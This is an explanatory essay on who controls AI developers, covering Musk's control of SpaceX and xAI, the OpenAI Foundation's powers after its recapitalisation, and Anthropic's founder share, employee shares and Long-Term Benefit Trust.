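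Musk's control has more visibly changed who owns xAI. In March 2025 xAI bought X, formerly Twitter, and in February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI. SpaceX's prospectus treats both as deals between companies under common control, because Musk controlled the buyer and the seller in each. SpaceX's investors became part-owners of an AI developer and a social network. Fortune (2026) reported that by the time SpaceX listed, it had already committed more than three-quarters of the expected proceeds, partly to repay debt held by X Corp, xAI investors and the investment firm Valor Equity Partners. That left less than $18 billion for the AI expansion.

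Antonio Gracias of Valor sits on SpaceX's board and on its pay and nominations committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on such committees but exempts controlled companies. SpaceX's outside shareholders had to rely on Musk's judgement about deals where he was on both sides, though none of this proves that the deals were unfair.

Musk's control of SpaceX also affects Anthropic, which competes with an AI developer he owns. SpaceX has a contract to supply Anthropic with computing power for $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Musk can decide, within the contract's terms, how SpaceX manages its data centres.

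### The case for a founder whom nobody can dismiss

The best-known defence of founder control is that good plans can look bad for years. In *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*, Goshen and Hamdani (2013) argue that founders want control mainly so that they can carry out their vision in their own way. They define a vision as any strategy that the founder believes will earn more than the market rate. The founder may be unable to prove this to investors, who may then stop the project too early. Secure control prevents that, and if the strategy works, all shareholders gain in proportion to their shares.

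Suppose the founder of Larch, the imaginary AI company from the first section, holds 10% of the equity and most of the votes. She wants to spend $1 billion on a new way of training models, but investors think it will fail. If it makes $10 billion, she gets $1 billion and they get $9 billion, which they would have missed if they had been able to stop her.

Meta has tested this argument. In 2022 Zuckerberg was spending heavily on virtual reality, and the investment firm Altimeter Capital publicly urged him to cut back. Meta's 2026 proxy statement shows that $100 invested in its shares at the end of 2020 had shrunk to $44 two years later. An ordinary board might have dismissed him. By the end of 2025 the same investment was worth $243, more than five times its value at the end of 2022, and annual profit had risen from $23 billion to $60 billion. But $100 invested in Meta's comparison group of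 companies at the end of 2020 had become $445.

Goshen and Hamdani's definition requires only that the founder sincerely believe in the plan, and sincere founders are often wrong. If the $1 billion project fails, Larch's founder bears $100 million of the loss. Her control could help with safety, since she could wait four months for her testers even while investors demanded a release. But she could also overrule the testers, who would have nobody to appeal to.

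### The case against keeping control for ever

In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017) accept for the sake of argument that founder control may be worth having when a company lists, but they object to making it permanent. A founder's skills may stop suiting the business, or the founder may grow old and pass control to heirs. Bebchuk and Kastiel cite the media company Viacom, where Sumner Redstone, in his nineties, still had about 80% of the votes and around 10% of the equity while courts heard disputes about his mental capacity.

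Founders also have little reason to give up control when it stops being useful. Suppose equal votes would make a company worth $10 billion more. A founder with 10% of the equity would gain $1 billion. If the pleasures and advantages of control are worth $3 billion to him, he'll keep it, though the other shareholders miss out on $9 billion. As he sells shares, he has even less reason to give up control, because his share of the gain shrinks.

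The statistical evidence mostly supports this argument, with some doubt about cause and effect. In an ordinary company, insiders' votes and cash-flow rights rise together, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, in *Extreme Governance* (2010), avoided this problem by compiling a list of American dual-class firms from 1995 to 2002, which made up about 6% of listed companies. Insiders in these firms held on average about 60% of the votes and 40% of the cash-flow rights. The firms' market value relative to their assets was higher where insiders had more of the cash-flow rights and lower where they had more of the votes.

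The extra votes may not have caused the low values, because founders who expect trouble might be the ones who insist on them. Gompers and his colleagues therefore repeated the test using features that predict a dual-class structure but shouldn't directly affect later value, such as whether the company was named after a person when it went public. The estimates were similar but less statistically certain. Their sample also predates today's AI companies by two decades and includes many family-run media firms.

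*The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2018) tracked American dual-class firms that had listed since 1980 against similar single-class firms. Investors valued the dual-class firms more highly on average at listing, but the premium faded and became a discount about six to nine years later. The wedge between insiders' voting power and their share of the equity also tended to grow as firms aged, which fits Bebchuk and Kastiel's explanation.

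Google listed in 2004 and Meta in 2012, so both are well past that age, while SpaceX is at the point where the average firm still had a premium. The average is a weak guide to any one company, and Alphabet has prospered. Share prices also don't measure whether a founder's control makes AI development safer. But the pattern is a good reason to think investors might reasonably grant founder control for a limited time. Founder control hasn't kept SpaceX from raising capital so far, since buyers who knew its terms took up the whole offering.

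### Ending the extra votes

A *sunset clause* is a charter rule that ends special voting rights on a set date or after an event, such as the founder's death or departure, a sale of the shares, or a fall in the founder's stake below a set level. Bebchuk and Kastiel favour a fixed term, such as ten or fifteen years, which shareholders unconnected to the founder could vote to extend. The Council of Institutional Investors, writing to SpaceX on behalf of pension funds and other large investors, asked for a seven-year limit unless each share class voted for a longer one (*Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering*, 2026).

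SpaceX's charter sets no time limit on the extra votes attached to Class B shares. These shares become ordinary one-vote shares when their holder sells them, but the charter exempts certain transfers to family members, trusts and charities, and some transfers for succession planning. Musk's heirs could therefore inherit his control. Investors at Meta and Alphabet have proposed phasing out unequal votes within seven years, but the founders have enough votes to defeat such proposals every year. Investors can obtain a time limit much more easily before a company lists, when the founder still needs their money.

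A fixed date for ending a founder's extra votes can fall at a bad moment, for example while an AI company is deciding whether a dangerous model is safe to release. A founder whose control is about to expire may also rush to finish a project in time. Ending the extra votes also gives other shareholders a larger share of the vote. If Alphabet's Class B shares dropped to one vote each, BlackRock's share of the votes would rise from 2.5% to about 5.4%, and the share held by Vanguard's funds would rise from about 3.5% to 7.4%. Those managers also hold large stakes in Meta and Microsoft, so a change that spreads power within Alphabet would give them more influence across the industry.

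Some of a founder's power doesn't depend on votes. *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law* (2023) argues that boards defer to chief executives whom investors regard as irreplaceable, even when shareholders could remove them. At SpaceX, Musk's equity alone might give him control. With one vote per share, he would have about 46% of the votes. At Meta's 2026 meeting, about four-fifths of the votes that Zuckerberg didn't hold were present. If turnout among SpaceX's other shareholders were the same, Musk would still cast a majority.

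## Does a nonprofit control OpenAI?

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, legally controls OpenAI because it appoints the company's directors, but it's doubtful that it does so in practice. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board they are supposed to supervise. The one time the nonprofit's directors dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, he was back within five days. Altman has none of the extra votes that protect Zuckerberg and Musk, and NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?* reports that he doesn't directly own any OpenAI shares.

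### A charity that needed investors

Altman, Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. The founders announced $1 billion in pledges, but the nonprofit had received only about $130 million by 2019, according to *Leaked Cap Table* (2026), an anonymous reconstruction of OpenAI's ownership.

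In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary and capped what investors could earn from it. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and the nonprofit would get anything above that. If a $10 million investment returned $3 billion, the investor would get $1 billion and the nonprofit $2 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds.

The nonprofit's board governed the subsidiary. Only a minority of the board's directors could hold financial stakes in the business, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Microsoft invested more than $13 billion from 2019 without getting a seat on the board, though it reportedly had a claim on about 49% of the profits, according to The Decoder.

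### Five days in November 2023

By November 2023 the board had six members: Altman, Brockman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. On Friday the 17th, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the board. They didn't need anyone's permission, and Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

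By Monday Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI laboratory. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised jobs to all OpenAI employees. Many employees also had money at stake, because a pending deal would have let them sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion.

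Late on Tuesday the directors gave in and reinstated Altman as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers.

The directors lost without being outvoted, and Hart and Moore's theory explains fairly well why. The directors could no longer shut the staff out of anything the staff needed. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to its technology, so it could offer the staff jobs with much the same resources.

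The directors also handled the dismissal badly. They gave staff and investors little explanation and had no lasting successor ready. A better-prepared board might have held out. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Altman then rejoined the board. The old directors had the legal right to dismiss him, but they could not make the dismissal last against opposition from the staff and the company's main supplier.

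### The plan to end nonprofit control

OpenAI soon needed much more capital, and investors wanted ordinary shares with no cap on returns. In December 2024 it proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that would run the business without the nonprofit's supervision. The nonprofit would receive shares and spend its money on charitable work. In early 2025 SoftBank made half of a planned $40 billion investment conditional on OpenAI restructuring by the end of the year.

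Two state attorneys general were obstacles to the plan. Kathy Jennings of Delaware represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". She had opened a review in October 2024, after news of the plan. Rob Bonta of California supervises charitable assets held in his state.

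Twelve former employees also objected, telling the court hearing Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the company had used the nonprofit's control to recruit staff and that removing it would betray the mission. Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law at UCLA, argued that the nonprofit would need to be paid for giving up control as well as for its claim on profits.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes this change of plan to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. They negotiated terms over the following months, and in October both agreed not to object to a *recapitalisation*, an exchange of the old ownership claims for new ones.

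Microsoft had to agree too, and it exchanged its claim on profits for about 27% of the ordinary shares. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft also gave up its exclusive right to provide OpenAI's cloud computing, and that OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

### What the Foundation holds

The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI's *Our structure* and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) set out the Foundation's rights.

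| What the Foundation holds | Terms | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | 26% at the recapitalisation, worth about $130 billion | New share issues dilute it |
| Warrant (a right to receive more shares later) | Pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years | Pays nothing below that price |
| Appointments | Sole power to appoint the company's directors | Lasts while the Foundation keeps its Class N shares |
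| Removals | Can replace directors at any time | Others may also be able to remove them |
| Approvals | Must agree to a sale of the company, a change of mission and most new stock that votes for directors | Mostly a power to block |
| Safety and Security Committee | Can require safeguards or halt a release | Its members come from the Foundation's board |

The funding rounds of 2026 probably cut the Foundation's equity to about 22% but did not reduce its power to appoint directors. That power comes from the Class N shares, and the company cannot issue more of them without the Foundation's approval. The Foundation would still appoint every director if its equity fell to 2%, while a founder with ten-vote shares could not keep a majority of the votes with so little equity. If the Foundation's appointment right counts as 100% of the votes for directors, its wedge (its share of the votes minus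 its share of the equity) is about 78 percentage points, compared with Zuckerberg's 48.

This separation of votes from equity hasn't deterred investors. Five months after the recapitalisation, OpenAI (2026) announced $122 billion in commitments from investors who could not elect any directors.

The Foundation's power to remove directors is less exclusive than its power to appoint them. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the original plan, describes the Foundation's right to hire directors as sole and its right to fire them as non-exclusive. California's memorandum likewise uses "sole" only for appointments. If other shareholders can remove directors, they could remove one who had voted to delay a profitable model, although they could not choose the successor.

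The Foundation's board could also give up the Class N shares voluntarily. It must give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before agreeing to a change of control or to a charter amendment that ends the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors. The memorandum doesn't let him veto either, although three weeks may be long enough for him to go to court.

### The power to stop a release

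The safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The memorandum also requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. He can attend every meeting of the company's board as an observer and receives the same information as its directors.

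On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, which is a stricter duty than directors of a public benefit corporation normally have. Much therefore depends on who decides what counts as a safety question. If testers want four more months and the head of sales calls that a scheduling matter, no definition in the memorandum would settle the disagreement.

The memorandum does not require the Foundation to staff the committee properly, although *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review published a year after the settlement, claims that it does. The memorandum does require the company to lend the Foundation staff, models and research without charge, and if the two disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could therefore get expert help, but much of that help would come from employees of the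 company the committee was checking.

### Did the nonprofit sell its claim too cheaply?

The recapitalisation removed the profit caps, so the nonprofit lost its claim to all profits above them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair exchange would have given the nonprofit more than half the shares, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

As a simplified example, suppose the investors' caps totaled $500 billion and the nonprofit received only anything above that.

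| Total paid to all owners | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | Nothing | $104 billion |
| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion, plus any gain from the warrant |

If *C* is the sum of the caps and *V* is the total payout, the nonprofit does better with the shares when 0.26*V* is greater than *V* − *C*, which means when *V* is less than about 1.35*C*. It gave up most of its claim on a very large payout in exchange for a more reliable share of a smaller one. How bad a bargain that was depends on the caps' actual total, which OpenAI hasn't published, and on the odds of an enormous payout.

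OpenAI replies that the warrant restores some of the lost gain. The share price must grow by about 16.6% a year to rise tenfold in 15 years. Judging by the valuations in the 2026 rounds, it has already roughly doubled. But OpenAI promises only "significant additional equity" above that threshold, so outsiders can't calculate how much of the old claim the warrant replaces.

The Foundation also got its wealth sooner. Taylor, in *Built to benefit everyone*, stressed that the Foundation would have major resources before AGI arrives. It began 2025 with about $14 million on hand. By year's end it held $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, according to the tax filing quoted by Slashdot.

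Most of this wealth is on paper, and it gives the Foundation a financial reason not to halt a release. If a delay cut OpenAI's $1.25 trillion value by 1%, a 22% stake would lose about $2.75 billion, compared with the Foundation's 2025 grants of about $41 million.

### Nine people on both boards

In June 2026 the Foundation had eight directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board. In July David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY joined both boards (Dina 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). In September Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined only the Foundation's board.

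The attorneys general had required a second Foundation-only director within a year. OpenAI had said one existing director would "transition" off the company's board. Instead, the Foundation appointed Christiano, and the number of people on both boards rose from seven to nine. *OpenAI Report Card* concludes that his appointment met the requirement about six weeks before the deadline, but calls the result the bare minimum.

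The overlap weakens the appointment right because most of the people who hold it would have to use it against themselves. A majority of the Foundation's board is six votes, so if Kolter and Christiano wanted to replace the company's directors over a dangerous release, they would need four more votes from people who sit on the board that approved it. When the other nine agree, these two cannot change the outcome, just as Meta's small shareholders cannot.

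The safety committee has a similar weakness. When Altman left it in September 2024, the four remaining members were Kolter, D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman also sat on both boards in June 2026.

OpenAI defends the overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance" and to keep the mission and commercial success advancing together. This argument has some merit, since a separate board that meets a few times a year may know too little to intervene. But Kolter gets the company's information without a vote on its board, and other Foundation directors could do the same. A board seat doesn't guarantee information either. Toner later said that the 2023 board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

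To manage the conflict, the memorandum also requires annual training for directors who sit on both boards, and most of the company's directors must be independent of its management. The company's own board decides who counts as independent. *OpenAI Report Card* questions how strictly the board judges this, citing a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which D'Angelo, Altman and Brockman reportedly held shares.

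The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition of Californian nonprofits, asked whether the Foundation was "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk", according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

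Weissman's claim is a little too strong, because the nonprofit's directors did dismiss Altman in 2023. Outsiders also can't see whether the safety committee has privately changed a release. But OpenAI seems to bear the burden of proof. Its defence depends on directors opposing decisions they have just helped to make, and shareholders can't vote on who sits on the Foundation's board.

### What a stock-market listing could change

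OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially filed a prospectus with the American securities regulator but had not chosen a listing date. Later that month, the New York Times reported that Altman would not accept a valuation below $1 trillion and that the listing might slip to 2027, according to The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* (2026).

In September Altman himself confirmed the delay in an interview with Fortune, reported in Estrada's *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (2026). He ruled out listing in 2026 but gave a different reason, saying OpenAI had too much work to do on safety and on cooperation with governments and other developers. Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026) quotes him calling 2026 an "ill-advised moment" to list. Both reasons may be true. By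 December OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

The June filing was confidential, so it didn't show the public what votes new shareholders would get. Under the memorandum, OpenAI needs the Foundation's written approval to give existing shares a vote in electing directors, or to create most kinds of new stock with such a vote. Class B shares are an exception, and the company can authorise more of them and issue them in acquisitions. If the Foundation keeps its present rights, people who buy OpenAI shares on the stock market won't be able to elect a director, however many shares they buy.

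Because one shareholder chooses its board, OpenAI would probably be exempt, like SpaceX, from stock exchange rules on independent directors. The memorandum still requires most directors to be independent, and all members of the audit, pay and nominations committees. OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without the California attorney general's written consent.

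## Who controls Anthropic: its founders, its trust or its shareholders?

Anthropic's seven co-founders control just over half of the votes on general matters, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Public shareholders cannot outvote either. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and look more independent than the directors of the OpenAI Foundation, most of whom also sit on the board they supervise. The trust has the stronger formal claim to control, because the board hires and dismisses the chief executive. But the founders probably have more control in practice, at least for now, because they run the company and the trust has been slow to use its powers.

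### Five classes of shares

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and NDTV Profit explains what each one does.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, staff and financial investors | One a share | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the seven co-founders | On limited matters | No |
| F (a single share) | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
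| N | Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T (a single share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four directors | No |

General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The votes of Class E, one of the five share classes, depend almost entirely on how many shares employees have pledged to charity, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus in his newsletter, thezvi. Class N also keeps the company's Public Benefit Fund, a charitable pool of shares, from voting.

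The Class F share has no fixed number of votes. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, explains that its weight adjusts at each vote so that it always carries 50.1%. If the Class A shares carry *A* votes, the Class F share carries

*F* = (0.501 / 0.499) × *A*,

or about 1.004 votes for every Class A vote. With 7.5 billion Class A shares, the single Class F share has about 7.53 billion votes. If Anthropic issued another billion Class A shares, it would have about 8.53 billion.

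Ten-vote shares, like those at Meta, slow a founder's loss of control, but a founder who sells enough of them still loses the majority. Anthropic's founders could sell most of their stock and keep 50.1% of the votes. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, says three of the seven founders must each keep a minimum number of shares. It also describes the design as an imitation of the one at Palantir, an American data-analysis company.

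### Four people with 7% of the company

The seven co-founders in Founder LLC each have one vote, and a majority normally decides how to vote the Class F share. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of them can therefore decide a general shareholder vote. The seven are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and chair of the board; Tom Brown; Jack Clark; Jared Kaplan; Sam McCandlish; and Christopher Olah. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and whom people often call a co-founder, isn't a member.

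If the founders can't produce a majority, the Class F votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the ordinary shareholders decide the outcome. Suppose three founders favour a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains. If 60% of the Class A votes are in favour, 60% of the Class F votes are also cast in favour and the proposal passes. According to Libnanews, some decisions inside Founder LLC need more than a simple majority.

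Each founder can also vote their own Class A shares as they like. Financial Express reports that after the listing each founder has about 3.2% of Class A, which carries 1.6% of the general votes. Together, the seven founders' Class A shares carry about 11.2% of the general votes. With the Class F share, they have about 61.3% when they all agree.

The founders' economic stake is much smaller than their voting stake. They still own about 13% of the company after selling about 24 million shares in the offering. The wedge between their voting and economic stakes is therefore about 48 percentage points, almost the same as Zuckerberg's at Meta. But Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes alone, whereas Amodei needs three other founders to reach one. Any four founders together own only about 7% of the company.

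Class N widens this gap. Dividing Anthropic's value by the offer price gives about 13 billion shares in all, and the founders' percentages imply that about 7.5 billion of these are Class A. Roughly two-fifths of the shares therefore have no general vote, which is why the founders' 13% of the equity amounts to about 22% of Class A.

### How the trust chooses its members and its directors

Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*. Shareholders have no say in the choice. Anthropic intends the trust to have five members with expertise in areas such as AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Neil Buddy Shah, who works in global health, chairs it. Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined when two founding trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zachary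 Robinson, left.

Two other founding trustees had left earlier, including Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Of the five people Anthropic originally selected, only Shah stayed. This turnover makes it harder for the trustees to build the knowledge and confidence they would need in a dispute with people who have run the company since 2021.

The trust has also been slow to use its main power, which is to elect directors. When Anthropic set it up in 2023, the trust could elect one of five directors, and this rose in steps to three by November 2024. It elected Jay Kreps, a software executive, in May 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, a year later. At the end of 2025 it had filled only two of its three seats. The board later grew to seven, and Business Standard reported in September 2026 that one seat was empty.

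The trust's right to elect a majority of the board doesn't give it a majority until it fills the seats. If it had chosen only three of six directors, they could block a decision but couldn't pass one on their own. There may be innocent reasons for the delay, since few people have the right experience and no conflicting interests.

### If shareholders want a new chief executive

Suppose Anthropic's revenue falls and every outside shareholder wants to replace Dario Amodei. Only the board can dismiss him. The shareholders can try to change the board, but outside holders of Class A have only about 38.7% of the general votes. If four founders oppose them, they lose the elections for all three seats that shareholders fill. In its prospectus, as quoted by Protos, Anthropic warns Class A buyers that they can't determine such elections "regardless of how they vote".

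The other six founders couldn't replace Amodei on their own either. They could elect three new directors, but those three would still need the support of at least one of the trust's four directors.

Only the trust could bring about the chief executive's dismissal without anyone else's help. It can't dismiss him directly, but it could replace the directors it appoints with people willing to do so, and their four votes would be a majority of a full board. Dissatisfied shareholders would therefore do best to lobby the trustees, but the trustees don't depend on shareholders for their positions and may think a fall in profit is a poor reason to replace him.

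Buying every Class A share on the market would not remove the powers of Founder LLC and the trust. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, Anthropic acknowledges that this design makes an unwanted merger or tender offer (a public offer to buy out shareholders) more difficult.

### If the trust wants to delay a release

Suppose the testers ask for four more months before Anthropic releases a model, the trustees agree, and all seven founders want to release it immediately. The trust can't order a delay. According to Libnanews, its role is to appoint directors and give advice, while the directors run the company. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, can halt a release itself.

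The trustees would have to act in steps:

- They would ask their four directors to vote for a delay.
- If any refused, they would remove them and elect others.
- The new majority would order the delay and, if Amodei ignored it, dismiss him.

The founders couldn't use the Class F share to stop the trust from replacing its directors, because the share gives them no power over those directors. The legal position quite clearly favours the trust here. But the trust would still need to learn of the plan early enough, find replacements who were ready to serve, and have all its own seats filled, and a company can release a model in less time than that would take.

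If the trust tried to dismiss the founders, their best response would probably be to threaten to leave, the tactic that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. Many staff might follow them. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, and much of their wealth is in its shares. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading. Google and Microsoft have the computing power to employ anyone who left. Dismissed founders might therefore find a new laboratory before the trust could replace them.

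The trustees have some advantages that OpenAI's old directors lacked. They could prepare a successor in advance, and they could explain a four-month delay to staff much more easily than a sudden dismissal. Anthropic has also recruited many people by promising to take safety seriously, so staff might divide instead of following the founders, though nobody outside the company can tell how many would stay.

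The board has its own safety and risk committee. In October 2026 its members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. A committee like this could settle many disagreements before the trustees needed to remove anybody.

### If most of the founders leave

As founders leave, their control can pass to fewer people before it ends. Each continuing founder has one vote in Founder LLC, so any three can direct the Class F share if five remain, and any two can if three remain. In the latter case, two people with less than 4% of the equity could control half the votes on general matters.

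If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. The whole process lasts about a year and a half from the day the fifth of the seven founders leaves. Libnanews reports that other events, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC, can also end the arrangement. Class E ends with Class F, according to Mowshowitz.

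This is a sunset clause, and it is better than SpaceX's in one respect, because Musk's heirs could inherit his control. But it has no fixed date and takes effect only when enough founders leave. The seven founders are fairly young and have stayed together since 2021. Bebchuk and Kastiel's objection to permanent founder control therefore applies for as long as three founders want to stay.

After Class F ends, the trust keeps its four board seats if the Class T share is still in place. Class A holders elect the other three directors and decide general matters. The trust would then be the strongest body in the company, with no founder group to rival it.

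The board would also become a *classified board*, in which directors serve staggered terms. The Reuters report on KSL describes three groups of similar size, each serving three years. Seven directors would divide into two groups of two and one of three, so a buyer of most of the Class A shares could replace only some of the shareholders' three directors each year. If the Class T share no longer existed, the buyer would need two annual elections to win a majority of the board. The delay could protect Anthropic from a hostile government or company that wanted its technology. It would also protect directors who perform badly, which is why most large American companies now elect the whole board every year.

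### Who can overrule the trust?

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained board seats. There were two ways to reach that majority under the charter in force before the listing.

| Route | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
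|---|---|---|
| All voting shares counted together | 75% | 85% |
| Three groups voting separately | A majority of the founders' shares, of the first-round investors' shares and of the later investors' voting shares | 75% of the founders' shares, 50% of the first-round investors' and 75% of the later investors' |

Amending the charter also required the board's approval. The second route gave the founders a veto and let them act with a total below 85%. Investors who wanted to remove the trust's powers against the founders' wishes had to use the first route.

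The second route could not stay the same after the listing, because it counted preferred shares, which are not among the five classes of common stock. Libnanews reports that Class T now has its own conditions for amendment, but doesn't give the majority they require. The size of that majority therefore matters a great deal, as does whether the Class F share counts towards it. The table shows how much support the seven founders would need from other Class A holders at three possible thresholds, leaving aside any Class E votes.

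| Threshold to change the trust's powers | Other Class A votes needed if Class F counts | Other Class A votes needed if Class F doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 14% | 57% |
| 75% | 35% | 68% |
| 85% | 61% | 81% |

The founders could get the votes they need from a few friendly funds if the threshold is two-thirds with Class F shares included, but they would have to persuade nearly everybody if it is 85% without those shares.

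Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The existence of Class E, the employees' shares, makes this plausible. Employees' votes could not change the outcome on general matters, where the founders already have 50.1% of the vote, so Class E must be for decisions that the Class F share cannot settle alone. Business Standard's report fits this, since it describes the employees' shares as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Changing the trust's powers is an obvious candidate for such a decision.

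That isn't proof, because the limited matters could be something else, such as a sale of the company. If Mowshowitz is right, the trust would be weakest in the situation it exists for, because delaying a profitable model would annoy both founders and employees, who could respond by rewriting the trust's powers. Class E might reduce this risk a little, since its votes go mostly to employees who have pledged shares to charity, and they may care less about the share price than their colleagues do.

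The trust could still be hard to overrule. Under Delaware's ordinary amendment rules, a board with four loyal trust directors could decline to propose the change, and the trust would also have a separate class vote on it. The founders would need either an exception already written into the charter or the trust agreement, like the one Anthropic announced in 2023, or the support of one of the trust's directors.

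### Anthropic's case for the design

Anthropic argues that people committed to its mission should be able to make decisions that cost money. In the prospectus it calls the seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. It also tells investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities and that its decisions may reduce the value of their shares. Investors bought the enlarged offering anyway, so this control structure doesn't seem to have cost Anthropic much capital.

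The best argument for this arrangement is that two groups with different interests check each other. Amodei can't do as he likes with the company, whereas Musk largely can at SpaceX. The founders have a strong interest in Anthropic's success, while the trustees have no financial interest in it. If a delay cut the company's value by 1%, each founder would lose about $200 million on paper at the offer price, and the trustees would lose nothing. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, so each would personally bear about $40 million of that loss, though they may care just as much about the money they intended to donate.

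Anthropic's public benefit status also gives its directors more freedom to refuse a takeover. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis compares its position with Twitter's when Musk bought the company. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties to shareholders by refusing, even if they thought him the wrong owner. Anthropic's directors could give weight to who the buyer was.

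### The critics' case

Critics of the trust disagree about whether it will do too little or too much. A group of scholars makes both arguments in EIN Presswire's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. They use the term "self-appointed mission guardians" for people who choose their own successors and can override investors. They argue that these guardians may give way to constant pressure from founders, investors and staff who own shares, because they gain nothing by pursuing the mission. The guardians also answer to nobody, so they may act rashly and harm both investors and the mission.

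The scholars cite OpenAI in 2023 and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's as examples of the second danger. They think this danger explains why Anthropic's designers let a supermajority of investors dismiss the trustees. That makes sense for investors, but the trust cannot protect the public from shareholders who can easily overrule the trustees, and if shareholders can't easily do so, nobody can correct trustees who misuse their power.

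So far the trust looks much more likely to do too little than too much. Mowshowitz describes it as a body for good governance more than for AI safety. Its members are accomplished in law, health and foreign policy, but judging whether a model is dangerous takes technical knowledge. Most of what they learn about Anthropic's models also presumably comes from Anthropic.

The trust's power to elect most of the board has given Anthropic's founders some extra freedom, because it makes Anthropic a controlled company. Anthropic has used the resulting exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put Daniela Amodei, one of the founders, on its nominating committee, according to the Reuters report on KSL.

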